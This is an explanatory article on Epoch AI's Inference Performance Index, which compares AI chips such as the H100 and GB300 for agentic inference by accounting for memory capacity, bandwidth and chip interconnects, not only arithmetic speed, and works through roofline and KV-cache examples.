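# Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index for comparing AI chips

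## What Epoch changed, and the terms needed to follow it

The Inference Performance Index, published by the research institute Epoch AI on 9 November 2026, measures how much work an AI chip can do during inference, which means running a trained model. Training is the earlier process that produces the model. The usual measure for both has been FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations a chip can do per second. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) adds memory and communication between chips to the comparison.

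Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced the index two days later in *The Epoch Brief*, writing that improvements in inference performance "can be much larger than raw compute speed (FLOP/s) suggests". For example, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), Nvidia's GB300 chip has roughly 25 times the capacity of Nvidia's older H100 on the index for long sessions with AI agents, though its arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast.

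Epoch AI is an independent nonprofit, founded in 2021, that keeps public databases of AI models, data centres and chips. Epoch says the Stanford AI Index and the UK government cite its research. Its data are also used in arguments about export controls, such as the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, which cites Epoch's records of large chip clusters. The unit Epoch uses to count chips therefore matters even to people who don't read chip specifications.

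### Counting chips as H100-equivalents

That unit has been the H100-equivalent, and Epoch still uses it alongside the new index. It comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database covering Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. These companies do not consistently disclose how many chips they sell, so Epoch estimates the numbers from revenue, prices and press reports. Most of its ranges span a factor of about two. It then converts each type of chip into a number of H100s:

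H100-equivalents = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)

Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

The "8-bit" in the formula is the number of bits used to store each number. According to Epoch AI's hardware database, formats with more bits are more precise but need more storage and computation. For H100-equivalents, Epoch accepts either FP8 (floating-point numbers) or INT8 (whole numbers), because it believes 8-bit formats are now widely used for inference and for training at the major labs. It uses the "dense" rating, which leaves out sparsity, a technique that raises a chip's rated speed by skipping zeros. Epoch chose the H100 as the reference because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024.

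All this was practical because turning a sales estimate into a total takes only one specification, the chip's peak arithmetic speed, which datasheets normally list. When that number is missing, a reasonable guess can replace it. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) found no 8-bit rating for Huawei's Ascend 910C and assumed about twice its 16-bit rating. The choice of number format also seldom changes the result much, because halving the bits usually doubles the peak speed on old and new chips alike. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, and The Decoder used the figure in its headline, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

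Epoch calls the H100-equivalent "an imperfect proxy" because real performance can differ from specifications on paper. For example, the sales table in Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* groups the H100 with the H200 and counts each chip of either type as one H100-equivalent. Yet the H200 has 141 GB of memory and the H100 has 80 GB, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a set of specifications from a semiconductor research firm. The H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed to satisfy US export rules, counts as about 0.15. The formula doesn't include memory, so adding memory doesn't raise a chip's score.

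By May, Epoch had moved partway towards a different measure. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how much text the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce, based on both their memory speed and their arithmetic speed. The estimate covered one model and included communication between chips in a general efficiency factor. The November index makes that communication part of the comparison. According to Nexithon Technologies, it expresses the result in GB300-equivalents, the number of GB300 chips that would provide the same inference capacity. On 18 November, Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026) applied the index to chip sales and compared the growth in inference capacity with 2.6× growth in 8-bit compute.

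### One request, from prompt to answer

Following one request through the hardware helps show why memory and links might matter. In May, Epoch used the example of Kimi K2.6, a model with publicly downloadable weights from the Chinese company Moonshot. Suppose a user sends it 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, often a word or part of one.

The model is a large collection of numbers called weights, which are fixed during training. Kimi K2.6 has about a trillion weights. They would take up 2 TB of memory in a 16-bit format, 1 TB in an 8-bit format, and 500 GB in the 4-bit format that Epoch AI assumed. Using fewer bits saves memory and speeds up arithmetic, but sometimes reduces accuracy.

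Kimi K2.6 is also a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its weights for each token. Its layers contain many separate blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. This greatly reduces the arithmetic, but the chips must still hold every expert in memory, because the next token or another user's request may need different ones. Epoch therefore counts only the active weights when it adds up operations, but all trillion weights when it works out how much data the chips must read to serve a batch of requests.

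The first phase of the request is prefill, in which the model processes all 8,000 input tokens at once. Every active weight contributes one multiplication and one addition per token. The model also relates each token to those before it through an operation called attention. For this, it computes two sets of numbers for each token, called keys and values, which the chips store in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. For 8,000 tokens of Kimi K2.6, at one byte per number, the cache takes up about 280 MB. That is small for a model of this size because Kimi K2.6 compresses its keys and values before storing them.

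In the next phase, decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so the chips cannot produce the answer in parallel the way they processed the input. At every step, they read weights from memory again, along with the KV cache for everything so far, and add the new token's keys and values to the cache. Without shortcuts, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 1,000 such steps. The user waits for prefill before seeing the first word, and decode determines how quickly the remaining words appear.

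### Memory and links

Memory capacity is how many gigabytes of fast memory a chip has for the weights and its working data. An H100 has 80 GB, so it takes at least seven to hold Kimi K2.6 in 4 bits. The usual server has eight, for a total of 640 GB. Once the weights are loaded, about 140 GB remains for the KV caches of all its current users.

Memory bandwidth is how many bytes per second a chip can read from that memory. Capacity limits how much data fits on the chip, while bandwidth limits how quickly the chip can use it. Newer chips tend to improve both. A rack of 72 GB300 chips can read 576 TB per second. At that theoretical rate, reading the 500 GB of weights once takes about 0.9 milliseconds.

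When a model spans several chips, the chips have to exchange intermediate results at every layer. A linked group, also called a scale-up domain, is the set of chips joined by the fastest interconnect. Traffic that leaves the group has to use a slower network. SemiAnalysis lists 900 GB/s per chip for the links inside a GB200 rack, and 800 Gbit/s (100 GB/s) for the network that connects B300 servers to one another. (The B300 is the same generation of chip as the GB300, sold in servers of eight.) The size of the group therefore determines how many chips can share one model without using the slower network.

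### Concurrency, output speed and throughput

A chip almost never works on one request alone. Concurrency is the number of requests it serves at the same time. Output speed is the number of tokens per second that one request receives, and throughput is the number of tokens per second that a chip produces over all its requests together. Nexithon Technologies reports that Epoch counts both concurrency and throughput per chip. While every request is in its decode phase, the three fit together simply:

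throughput = concurrency × output speed

Operators would like both factors to be high, but raising one lowers the other. Serving many users at once helps because, as Tom's Hardware explains, inference consists largely of matrix multiplication, which is more efficient when the chip handles many requests in a batch. Part of the gain comes from the fact that requests in a batch can share a single read of the weights. But a larger batch also adds work to each step, and past some point every user waits longer for the next token.

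The number of simultaneous requests can greatly change both a system's total output and its speed for each request. On 23 November, the benchmarking consortium MLCommons published results for the Vera Rubin NVL72, the Nvidia rack that follows the GB300. With five simultaneous requests, the system produced 804 tokens per second, or 161 for each request. With 1,536 requests, it produced 48,929 tokens per second, but only 32 for each request, and one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token. The two totals are for the whole system and would have to be divided by its number of chips to give throughput in Epoch's sense.

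A chip's throughput therefore depends on the output speed an operator promises users, so a fair comparison has to measure both chips at the same promised speed. In its May estimate, Epoch AI assumed that users expect at least 35 tokens per second. The Vera Rubin result at 1,536 requests has high throughput but would narrowly miss that standard, although it comes from a different test.

### Agentic workloads

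The index covers agentic workloads, long sessions in which a model works through many steps and calls on tools such as a search engine or a code editor. A short chat may end after one question and answer, but an agent repeats that cycle many times without a person in between. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) gives the example of an agent that researches a company for an investor. It queries financial databases, searches the news, hands part of the work to a second agent and then writes a recommendation. The tokens from each step become part of the input to the next. Koparkar, who writes for Nvidia, which sells AI chips, cites data from the model marketplace OpenRouter that put agentic workloads at 15 times the tokens of a simple chat request.

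The requests differ in length as well as volume. Epoch AI modelled general use with 8,000 input tokens per 1,000 of output, and agents with 25,000 and 128,000 input tokens per 1,000 of output. The KV cache grows in proportion to the input, so Kimi K2.6 needs about 4.5 GB of cache for a single request with 128,000 input tokens. The 140 GB left over on the eight-chip H100 server would hold the caches for 500 requests at 8,000 tokens, but only 31 at 128,000.

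Most of that input has already been processed in earlier turns. SemiAnalysis's AgentX benchmark replays real coding sessions, in which the context grows with every turn and the cache supplies most of each request. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) puts the reused share above 95 percent. At 95 percent, the chips would need to prefill only 6,400 tokens of a 128,000-token input. They would still have to store the cache for all 128,000 tokens and read it during decode. If the cache does not fit in fast memory while the agent waits for a tool to finish, the operator must either move it to slower storage or recompute it later.

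Quilici and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that long, multi-turn agentic work now dominates the traffic of production systems. An index built around long agentic sessions therefore tests chips on work that many of them do all day, though it may be less suited to a chatbot that handles short questions and answers.

### The H100 and the GB300 on paper

The H100 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation and the GB300 to Blackwell Ultra. "GB300" here means one of the 72 chips in a GB300 NVL72 rack.

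| Per chip | H100 | GB300 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic, without sparsity | about 1,980 TFLOP/s | about 5,000 TFLOP/s | 2.5 |
| Memory capacity | 80 GB | 278 GB usable | 3.5 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 2.4 |
| Interconnect bandwidth, each direction | 450 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 2 |
| Size of linked group | 8 chips | 72 chips | 9 |

A TFLOP/s is a trillion operations per second. The memory capacities and the H100's memory bandwidth come from SemiAnalysis. Sources differ slightly on the GB300's capacity, since the rack total that Epoch AI uses comes to 288 GB per chip, some of which is not available to the user. The GB300's memory bandwidth is the rack's 576 TB/s divided by its 72 chips, or 8 TB/s.

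SemiAnalysis rates AMD's MI300X at 2,615 TFLOP/s in 8 bits, and Epoch AI counts the MI300X as 1.32 H100-equivalents. For the arithmetic row, dividing 2,615 by 1.32 gives about 1,980 TFLOP/s for the H100, and multiplying that by the ratio of 2.5 gives about 5,000 for the GB300.

The GB300 link bandwidth is SemiAnalysis's figure for the GB200, whose rack uses the same generation of interconnect. Nvidia often quotes 900 GB/s for the H100, but that adds the two directions together. The limit of eight Hopper chips per group comes from Wccftech.

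No row comes close to a factor of 25. The 8-bit comparison leaves out one advantage of the GB300, a 4-bit format that Nvidia introduced after the H100. The GB300 reaches 15,000 TFLOP/s in that format, three times its 8-bit speed, whereas halving the bits normally only doubles the speed. A model that runs in 4 bits on the GB300 and in 8 bits on the H100 therefore gets about 7.6 times the arithmetic speed, which is still well short of 25.

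## Theory: why arithmetic speed alone misjudges inference

A chip can multiply numbers only as fast as its memory supplies them. During decode, it reads many weights and performs few operations on each, so its arithmetic units are idle most of the time. The share of its rated speed that it can use depends on how many operations it performs per byte read.

### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline model

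Engineers call this ratio arithmetic intensity. The roofline model, which Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, credit to Williams, Waterman and Patterson, turns it into an upper limit on speed. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the limit as:

attainable FLOP/s = the lesser of peak FLOP/s and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

On a graph, the limit rises in a straight line with intensity until it reaches the chip's peak, then stays flat. The line bends at the ridge point, which equals peak FLOP/s divided by bandwidth. Memory sets the limit below this point and arithmetic sets it above. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) puts the H100's ridge point at about 295 operations per byte for 16-bit numbers, or 989.5 TFLOP/s divided by 3.35 TB/s. 8-bit formats double the arithmetic speed but leave bandwidth unchanged,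 so the ridge point rises to 591.

When the chip decodes a single request, it performs two operations with each 16-bit weight, which occupies two bytes. That is one operation per byte, so it can use only 3.35 of its 989.5 TFLOP/s, about 0.3 percent. Doubling the chip's arithmetic speed without changing its memory would not give the user any more tokens per second.

Storing the weights in fewer bits raises the arithmetic intensity, because each byte holds more weights. At 4 bits the chip performs four operations per byte, which is still far below the ridge point.

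### Sharing each read among many requests

Requests in a batch share each read of the weights, so batching raises the intensity. With 16-bit weights, the intensity equals the number of requests, and an H100 needs about 295 of them before the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights from memory. Up to that point, considering only the weights, adding requests produces more tokens per step with almost no increase in step time.

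Mixture-of-experts models need much larger batches to keep a chip's arithmetic units busy. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, so each expert receives on average 1/32 of the batch. Yuan and Long calculate that an H100 would need about 148 requests for an ordinary model with 4-bit weights and about 4,700 for DeepSeek-R1. The 4,700 figure is somewhat high because every token uses the model's attention weights. Each token uses 37 billion of the model's 671 billion weights, or about 1/18, which gives about 2,700 requests. That is still far more than the 500 short requests that an eight-chip H100 server has room for in the Kimi K2.6 example.

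Measured speeds fit this picture. Yuan and Long cite a server of eight H100s that produced 620 tokens per second with DeepSeek-R1. At two operations per active weight for each token, that comes to 46 TFLOP/s, or 0.6 percent of the server's 16-bit peak. DeepSeek spreads the model's experts over 144 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links, and reaches about 20 to 25 percent. Yuan and Long are arguing for chips with cheaper, slower memory, so they have a reason to stress how much arithmetic capacity goes unused. But the 0.6 percent figure is easy to check.

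### Why long inputs limit batching

Requests can share the weights, but each has its own KV cache. *Coverage-Verified Sparse Attention* (2026) counts the bytes that a chip must read at each decode step as:

bytes per step = weights + number of requests × KV cache per request

Weights account for most of the memory reads when inputs are short, but caches overtake them as inputs grow. For Meta's Llama-3-70B, Singh calculates 327,680 bytes of cache per token. The model has 80 layers, and each layer stores a key and a value for each of eight attention heads. Each key or value consists of 128 two-byte numbers. At 128,000 tokens the cache reaches 42 GB, compared with 140 GB for the weights, so four such requests together read more cache data than weight data.

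Adding requests doesn't raise the number of operations per byte of cache read, because each request adds bytes and operations in the same proportion. In Llama-3-70B, eight query heads share each stored key and value, so attention performs about eight operations per byte. Even with the work on the weights included, an unlimited batch of 128,000-token requests would reach only about 11 operations per byte, which would limit the H100 to about 4 percent of its peak 16-bit speed.

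*Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a study from Nvidia's research arm, also reports low calculated intensities. With 32 requests, they are about 42 operations per byte for the larger Llama-3-405B and 90 for DeepSeek-V3. The caches also have to fit in memory. In the same study, one Llama-3-405B request with 64,000 tokens needs almost 16 GB of cache, so 32 requests need 504 GB, before counting the weights.

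Arithmetic speed can limit attention in models that compress their keys and values. DeepSeek's models store one set of 576 numbers per token and layer, which all 128 attention heads use. This makes the cache much smaller but adds arithmetic, because each head must work with the longer compressed form. With these dimensions, attention performs about 240 operations per byte at 16 bits, close to the H100's ridge point of 295. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) concludes that arithmetic often becomes the limit for such models at inputs as short as ten thousand tokens. The general rule in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, that memory bandwidth limits attention at any batch size, therefore doesn't hold for all current models, and FLOP/s matters more for a model like Kimi K2.6 than for Llama.

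### A worked example

The following example shows how these limits can affect a comparison between chips. It is an illustration with round numbers, not Epoch's calculation.

Suppose a model has 500 GB of weights, and the chips read all of them at each step. The operator promises every user 50 tokens per second, so a step can take no more than 20 milliseconds. In that time, an H100 can read 67 GB. If eight H100s share the model, each must read 62.5 GB of weights, which leaves time to read 4.5 GB of KV caches.

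A GB300 can read 160 GB in the same 20 milliseconds. In a rack of 72, each chip has only about 7 GB of weights to read, which leaves about 153 GB for caches. That is 34 times as much as on the H100, although the GB300's bandwidth is only 2.4 times as high. If each request has 280 MB of cache, as with Kimi K2.6 at 8,000 tokens, an H100 can serve 16 requests and a GB300 about 550.

At 10 tokens per second, a step can take 100 milliseconds. An H100 could then read 335 GB, but it holds only 80 GB, so capacity becomes the limit. After the weights, 17.5 GB remains on each H100 and about 281 GB on each GB300, and the ratio falls to about 16. (This uses the GB300's full 288 GB. With the 278 GB that users can access, the ratio is 15.5.)

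Both cases follow from one formula:

room for cache per chip = the lesser of (bandwidth × step time) and memory capacity, minus the chip's share of the weights

| Tokens per second per request | Cache per H100 | Cache per GB300 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.5 GB | 281 GB | 16 |
| 35 | 17.5 GB | 222 GB | 13 |
| 42 | 17.3 GB | 184 GB | 11 |
| 50 | 4.5 GB | 153 GB | 34 |
| 53 | 0.7 GB | 144 GB | about 200 |

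The ratio first falls as the promised speed rises, because bandwidth begins to limit the GB300 at about 28 tokens per second but the H100 only at about 42. Above 42, the H100's room for cache shrinks quickly, so the ratio rises. At 54 tokens per second, the eight H100s can no longer read their weights in time, so they cannot serve any users. A ratio such as 34 therefore depends as much on the chosen speed as on the chips.

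It depends even more on how many chips share the weights. If 72 H100s could share the model as easily as 72 GB300s, each would have about 60 GB left for caches at 50 tokens per second, and the ratio would fall to 2.5. Operators can spread a model over many H100 servers, as DeepSeek's 144-chip system shows, but must then send data over the slower network between servers. The example stops at eight H100s, which amounts to assuming that this slower network rules out larger groups. It also assumes that communication inside each group takes no time.

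The calculation also assumes that chips reach their rated bandwidth. Erdil assumes that an H100 sustains about 75 percent of it. At that rate, each H100 could read only 50 GB in 20 milliseconds, less than its share of the weights, so the server would miss the target of 50 tokens per second. The ratio of 16 at the lower speed would not change, because it depends on memory capacity. Software can cause further delays. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measures the combined loss by dividing the theoretical reading time by the median time of 30 real decode steps.

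Limits on arithmetic speed could reduce the GB300's advantage. If each chip serves 550 requests at 50 tokens per second each, it must produce about 27,000 tokens per second. With 37 billion active weights, as in DeepSeek-R1, this takes about 2,000 TFLOP/s, or 40 percent of the GB300's 8-bit peak. Attention with DeepSeek's dimensions would add about 3,700 TFLOP/s at 8,000 tokens per request, taking the total past the peak. The chips would also have to process new inputs (prefill), which the example leaves out.

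### Splitting a model across chips

How much the chips must communicate depends on how the operator divides the model. In tensor parallelism, each chip holds a piece of every large weight matrix. Each chip can compute only part of each result, so the chips must exchange their parts and add them up, a step called an all-reduce, before the next calculation can start. Erdil counts four all-reduces per layer in a standard model split over many chips, and the chips repeat them for every new token.

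The messages are small. For a batch of 100 requests and a model that represents each token as 10,000 two-byte numbers, one exchange involves 2 MB of data. By Erdil's estimate, moving it takes about 16 microseconds inside an H100 server. But every exchange also has a delay that doesn't depend on its size. From the code of Nvidia's communication software, Erdil derives this approximation:

delay = 6.8 µs + 1.2 µs × (chips per server − 1) + 10 µs × log₂(number of servers)

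Eight chips in one server wait about 15 microseconds per exchange, and sixteen chips in two servers wait about 25. A model with 80 layers needs 320 exchanges per token, so the delays add up to about 5 milliseconds in one server and 8 milliseconds across two. At 50 tokens per second, the whole decode step must finish within 20 milliseconds. Ma and Patterson (2026) argue in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that delay matters more than bandwidth for the small, frequent messages sent during decode.

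Expert parallelism puts different experts on different chips. At each mixture-of-experts layer, a chip sends a token's intermediate result to the chips holding the experts chosen for that token, and those chips send their results back. The amount of data sent per token depends mainly on how many experts the token uses. Once there are more chips than active experts, adding chips hardly increases this traffic, so Erdil thinks expert parallelism needs far less communication than tensor parallelism across large groups of chips.

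The traffic can still be heavy. Suppose each chip handles 100 requests and sends each token's 20 KB intermediate result to eight experts. It may then have to send 16 MB per layer and receive as much back. Erdil gives 450 GB/s in each direction for the links inside an H100 server and 50 GB/s per chip for the network between servers. Over 60 layers, sending the data out and back would take about 4 milliseconds at the faster rate and 38 at the slower one, almost twice the 20 milliseconds available.

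These are upper limits, because some experts will be on the same chip or in the same server, and good software can do other work during the transfers. DeepSeek's system shows that large groups of older chips can work well. But in a rack of 72 GB300s, each chip can reach the other 71 over the fast links, so the operator can spread the experts widely without relying on those techniques.

Operators can also use pipeline parallelism, in which each chip holds a different set of layers and passes its result to the next chip. This needs little communication and helps a large model fit in memory, but the chips process each token one after another, so users don't get faster answers.

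Davies and colleagues estimated how fast inference can run despite the delays. They modelled a chip based on Nvidia's Blackwell generation and assumed that an exchange takes 0.2 microseconds in small groups of chips and 1.5 in large ones, much less than in Erdil's formula. For one user of Llama-3-405B with 4,000 tokens of input, they calculated 86 tokens per second on eight chips and 776 on 128. Even with very fast links, sixteen times as many chips gave about nine times the speed.

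### Erdil's model of inference

Erdil wrote the 2025 paper at Epoch AI to work out how fast and how cheaply an operator can serve a given model. It starts with one chip and short inputs:

time per token = the greater of pN / B and 2Nb / C

Here N is the number of weights, p the bytes per weight, B the memory bandwidth, b the number of requests in the batch, and C the chip's FLOP/s. The first term is the time to read the weights and the second is the time for the arithmetic. The model takes the greater of the two because a chip can read and calculate at the same time. The two times are equal when b = pC / 2B, which gives the same 295 requests for an H100 with 16-bit weights. In this simple case, a smaller batch leaves some of the chip's arithmetic capacity unused, and a larger one makes users wait longer without making tokens cheaper.

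For n chips that divide the model by tensor parallelism, Erdil splits the work among them and adds the communication delays:

time per token = L × r × t + the greater of pN / nB and 2Nb / nC

L is the number of layers, r the number of exchanges per layer, and t the delay of one exchange. More chips shorten the reading and arithmetic but lengthen each exchange. Erdil approximates that delay as t = 2h × (√n − 1), where h is the time data takes to pass from one chip to the next, about one microsecond. Beyond a certain number of chips, adding more slows the model down. For Llama 3 70B with 16-bit weights, the fastest group has 26 H100s and produces 234 tokens per second for each request. For large models, the shortest possible time is roughly:

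minimum time per token ≈ 3 × (L × r × h)^(2/3) × (pN / B)^(1/3)

Because of the cube root, doubling the memory bandwidth shortens the time by only about 20 percent. Groq's chips allow a rough check. They keep the weights in memory with up to 80 TB/s of bandwidth, about 24 times the H100's. The cube root of 24 is 2.9, so they should be about 2.9 times as fast. Erdil reports that Groq was generally two to three times as fast as the fastest provider using Nvidia chips.

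The full model includes long inputs, mixture-of-experts models and the limited bandwidth between chips:

time per token = communication and start-up delays + the greater of (bytes read / nB) and (operations / nC)

The bytes read include the KV caches and the other intermediate numbers that the chips read and write. The operations include attention. Erdil also allows for the fact that a small batch may not use every expert. If s is the total number of experts divided by the number each token uses, and tokens choose experts at random, the expected share of expert weights that the chips read is:

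share read = 1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

DeepSeek-R1 uses 8 of its 256 experts for each token, so a batch of 100 requests uses about 96 percent of the expert weights, while a batch of eight uses 22 percent.

This matters for the worked example, which assumed that the chips read every weight. With 128,000-token requests of 4.5 GB each, eight H100s have room for at most 31 requests. By Erdil's formula, 31 requests would use about 63 percent of the expert weights. Treating all 500 GB as expert weights, each H100 would read about 39 GB of weights and 17.5 GB of cache per step, less than the 67 GB it can read in 20 milliseconds. Memory capacity would then limit the H100s, even at 50 tokens per second, and the GB300's advantage would fall from 34 to about 9. The formula also applies to the GB300 rack, but the rack's batch is so large that it uses nearly all the experts.

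To find the cost of each token, Erdil multiplies the time per token by the number of chips and their rental price, then divides by the batch size. Comparing many combinations of chips and batch sizes gives the lowest cost at each speed. Communication delay is the main obstacle to fast decode for short inputs. For long inputs, the main obstacle in models with ordinary attention is reading the KV cache. Mistral Large 2, for example, has 244 GB of weights and needs 36 GB of cache for each request of 100,000 tokens, so the chips read more cache than weights once the batch reaches seven requests.

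The model fits market data from 2024 fairly well, but its first estimate for Llama 3 70B was too pessimistic. Even with 8-bit weights, it predicted a worse combination of speed and price than the leading provider offered. Erdil could explain the gap with speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them together, so one read of the weights can produce more than one token.

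Erdil also compared three generations of Nvidia chips on Llama 3 70B, from the V100 to the H100. At a fixed cost per token, each generation raised output speed by only around 25 percent. This result isn't directly comparable to Epoch's estimate of a 25-fold gain from the H100 to the GB300, because Epoch's index compares chips' capacity without adjusting for price, and Erdil's comparison stops at the H100, before 72-chip racks. Still, a chip that can serve far more users will not necessarily serve each of them much faster.

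### Training and prefill

During prefill, a chip can use each weight for every input token before reading the next weight. With 16-bit weights, the intensity is therefore roughly the number of input tokens. An 8,000-token input gives about 8,000 operations per byte, far above the H100's ridge point of 295, so even one request can keep the arithmetic units busy.

Erdil estimates that prefill uses 50 percent or more of an H100's peak arithmetic speed, compared with about 17 percent for decode in one efficient configuration of Llama 3 70B. This would make output tokens about three times as expensive as input tokens, and Erdil notes that OpenAI used that ratio in its prices for GPT-4o.

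Mixture-of-experts models need longer inputs to reach the ridge point. With DeepSeek-R1's proportions and 8-bit weights, an H100 reaches it at about 5,400 input tokens. A new conversation with a long document easily exceeds that, but an agent that adds a few hundred tokens to a cached conversation does not, unless the chip processes new input from several requests together.

Training resembles prefill because the text already exists and the model can process many tokens at once. It also runs for weeks with no user waiting for the next word, so developers can use large batches and break communication into smaller pieces that overlap with calculation. Erdil points out that this adds delays acceptable in training but too long for fast decode. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) cites a range of 20 to 70 percent of peak arithmetic speed for training. FLOP/s is still an imperfect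 measure for training, but it is much closer to what a chip achieves than in small-batch decode.

The balance between prefill and decode therefore affects how misleading FLOP/s is as a measure of a chip. Davies and colleagues report that DeepSeek assigned ten times as many servers to decode as to prefill for its V3 model. An operator with that balance would gain little from a chip that improved only prefill.

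### How memory fell behind arithmetic

Decode leaves so much arithmetic unused partly because chip designers increased FLOP/s faster than memory bandwidth for many years. Epoch AI's 2023 study covered 47 AI chips used between 2010 and 2023. It found that 32-bit arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years, while memory capacity doubled every 4 years and memory bandwidth every 4.1. At those rates, arithmetic speed grows about 20-fold in a decade, but bandwidth only 5.4-fold. Ma and Patterson report that 64-bit arithmetic speed on Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while bandwidth rose 17-fold.

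Newer memory has improved faster than the older trend. According to Ma and Patterson, a stack of high-bandwidth memory delivers 819 GB/s in the generation introduced in 2022 and 2,048 GB/s in the 2026 generation. Nvidia also raised the number of stacks per chip from five on the H100 to eight on its successors. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped since 2022 is growing 4.1-fold per year, but this mostly reflects how many chips companies are buying, so it cannot be compared with the trends for individual chips.

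Despite these improvements, Ma and Patterson expect the gap to keep growing. In recent Nvidia chips, 8-bit arithmetic speed has grown only slightly more than bandwidth since the H100. Yuan and Long calculate an 8-bit ridge point of 591 operations per byte for the H100, 412 for the H200 and 584 for the B200. The GB300's figures of about 5,000 TFLOP/s and 8 TB/s give 625. But in the GB300's fast 4-bit format, the ridge point rises to 1,875, so an operator needs even more work per byte to use the full speed.

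The long-run gap therefore explains why both chips have idle arithmetic units during decode, but not why the GB300 gains so much more on Epoch's index than in FLOP/s. The GB300's larger advantages over the H100 are in memory capacity and especially in the number of chips linked together.

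## How the Inference Performance Index works and what it reports

In the worked example above, the GB300's advantage over the H100 changed with the promised output speed and input length. An index must hold such factors constant for its scores to reflect differences between chips. According to Nexithon Technologies, Epoch fixes the workload and estimates each chip's inference capacity on it. The workloads are agentic, and Li compares the hardware on arithmetic, memory and communication between chips. Nexithon Technologies describes the results as modelled capacity, so they are calculated rather than measured on real machines.

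### From capacity to GB300-equivalents

A chip's score is a ratio:

GB300-equivalents per chip = the chip's inference capacity ÷ a GB300's capacity on the same workload

A GB300 in a 72-chip rack scores 1 by definition. The ratios that Nexithon Technologies reports give the scores of two other Nvidia chips:

| Chip | 8-bit arithmetic (GB300 = 1) | Index score (GB300 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GB300, in a rack of 72 | 1 | 1 |
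| B300, in a server of eight | close to 1 | about 0.53 |
| H100 | 0.4 | about 0.04 |

The H100's index score is a tenth of its arithmetic score. By arithmetic speed, 100,000 H100s equal 40,000 GB300s, which would fill about 556 racks. By the index, they provide as much capacity for agentic work as 4,000 GB300s, or about 56 racks.

The 4,000 GB300s would be a poor replacement for the older cluster in training a model, because they would have only a tenth of its 8-bit arithmetic speed. FLOP/s remains the better guide for training, for the reasons given in the previous section.

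The new unit also changes how much new chips seem to add. If an operator with 900,000 H100s buys 100,000 GB300s, its total arithmetic speed rises by 28 percent, but its inference capacity rises almost fourfold, from 36,000 GB300-equivalents to 136,000. Agentic inference capacity can therefore grow faster than 8-bit compute, as Li found for the world's chips.

### Where a factor of 25 could come from

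B300s and H100s both come in linked groups of eight, but the B300 scores 25 and the H100 scores 1.9, which implies that a B300 has about 13 times an H100's capacity. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the newer chip and its memory rather than from the larger linked group.

The simple example from the previous section gives a similar number. In that example, a model with 500 GB of weights, running at 10 tokens per second, left each H100 in a group of eight with 17.5 GB for KV caches. If a B300 has the same 288 GB of memory as a GB300, each chip in a group of eight would have about 226 GB left, 13 times as much.

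The close match is partly luck, because the ratio depends heavily on the size of the model. When memory capacity is the limit, eight H100s and 72 GB300s have this much room for caches:

| Size of the weights | Cache per H100 | Cache per GB300 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 GB | 67.5 GB | 287 GB | 4 |
| 300 GB | 42.5 GB | 284 GB | 7 |
| 500 GB | 17.5 GB | 281 GB | 16 |
| 550 GB | 11.3 GB | 280 GB | 25 |
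| 600 GB | 5 GB | 280 GB | 56 |

The GB300 column barely changes. The ratio rises because the weights use up nearly all of the H100s' memory, and a 640 GB model leaves no room for any user. A 550 GB model gives a factor of 25, but this is not evidence of which model Epoch used. Memory limits are enough to produce a factor this large, and a modest change in the assumed model can double it or cut it by a third.

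For very small models the ratio approaches 3.6, the ratio of the two chips' memory capacities, which is still more than the 2.5-fold difference in arithmetic speed. So as long as memory capacity is the limit, FLOP/s understates the GB300's advantage for models of any size, though the amount varies widely.

The ratio also depends on the promised output speed, which Nexithon Technologies doesn't state when it gives the factor of 25. The factor is therefore best treated as a result for particular agentic work, and multiplying every H100 by 0.04 is not a reliable way to estimate how many people a chatbot could serve.

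### Chips from other companies

The older unit, the H100-equivalent, gives a starting point for comparing chips that Nvidia did not design. Dividing each chip type's H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's sales table by the number of chips gives its arithmetic score. The table below adds the TPUv7's score of 2.3 and converts all the scores to GB300-equivalents. These scores compare only 8-bit arithmetic and are not index scores.

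| Chip | Designer | 8-bit arithmetic (H100 = 1) | 8-bit arithmetic (GB300 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPUv7 | Google | 2.3 | 0.92 |
| TPU v6e | Google | 0.93 | 0.37 |
| TPU v5p | Google | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| MI300X | AMD | 1.32 | 0.53 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 0.77 | 0.31 |
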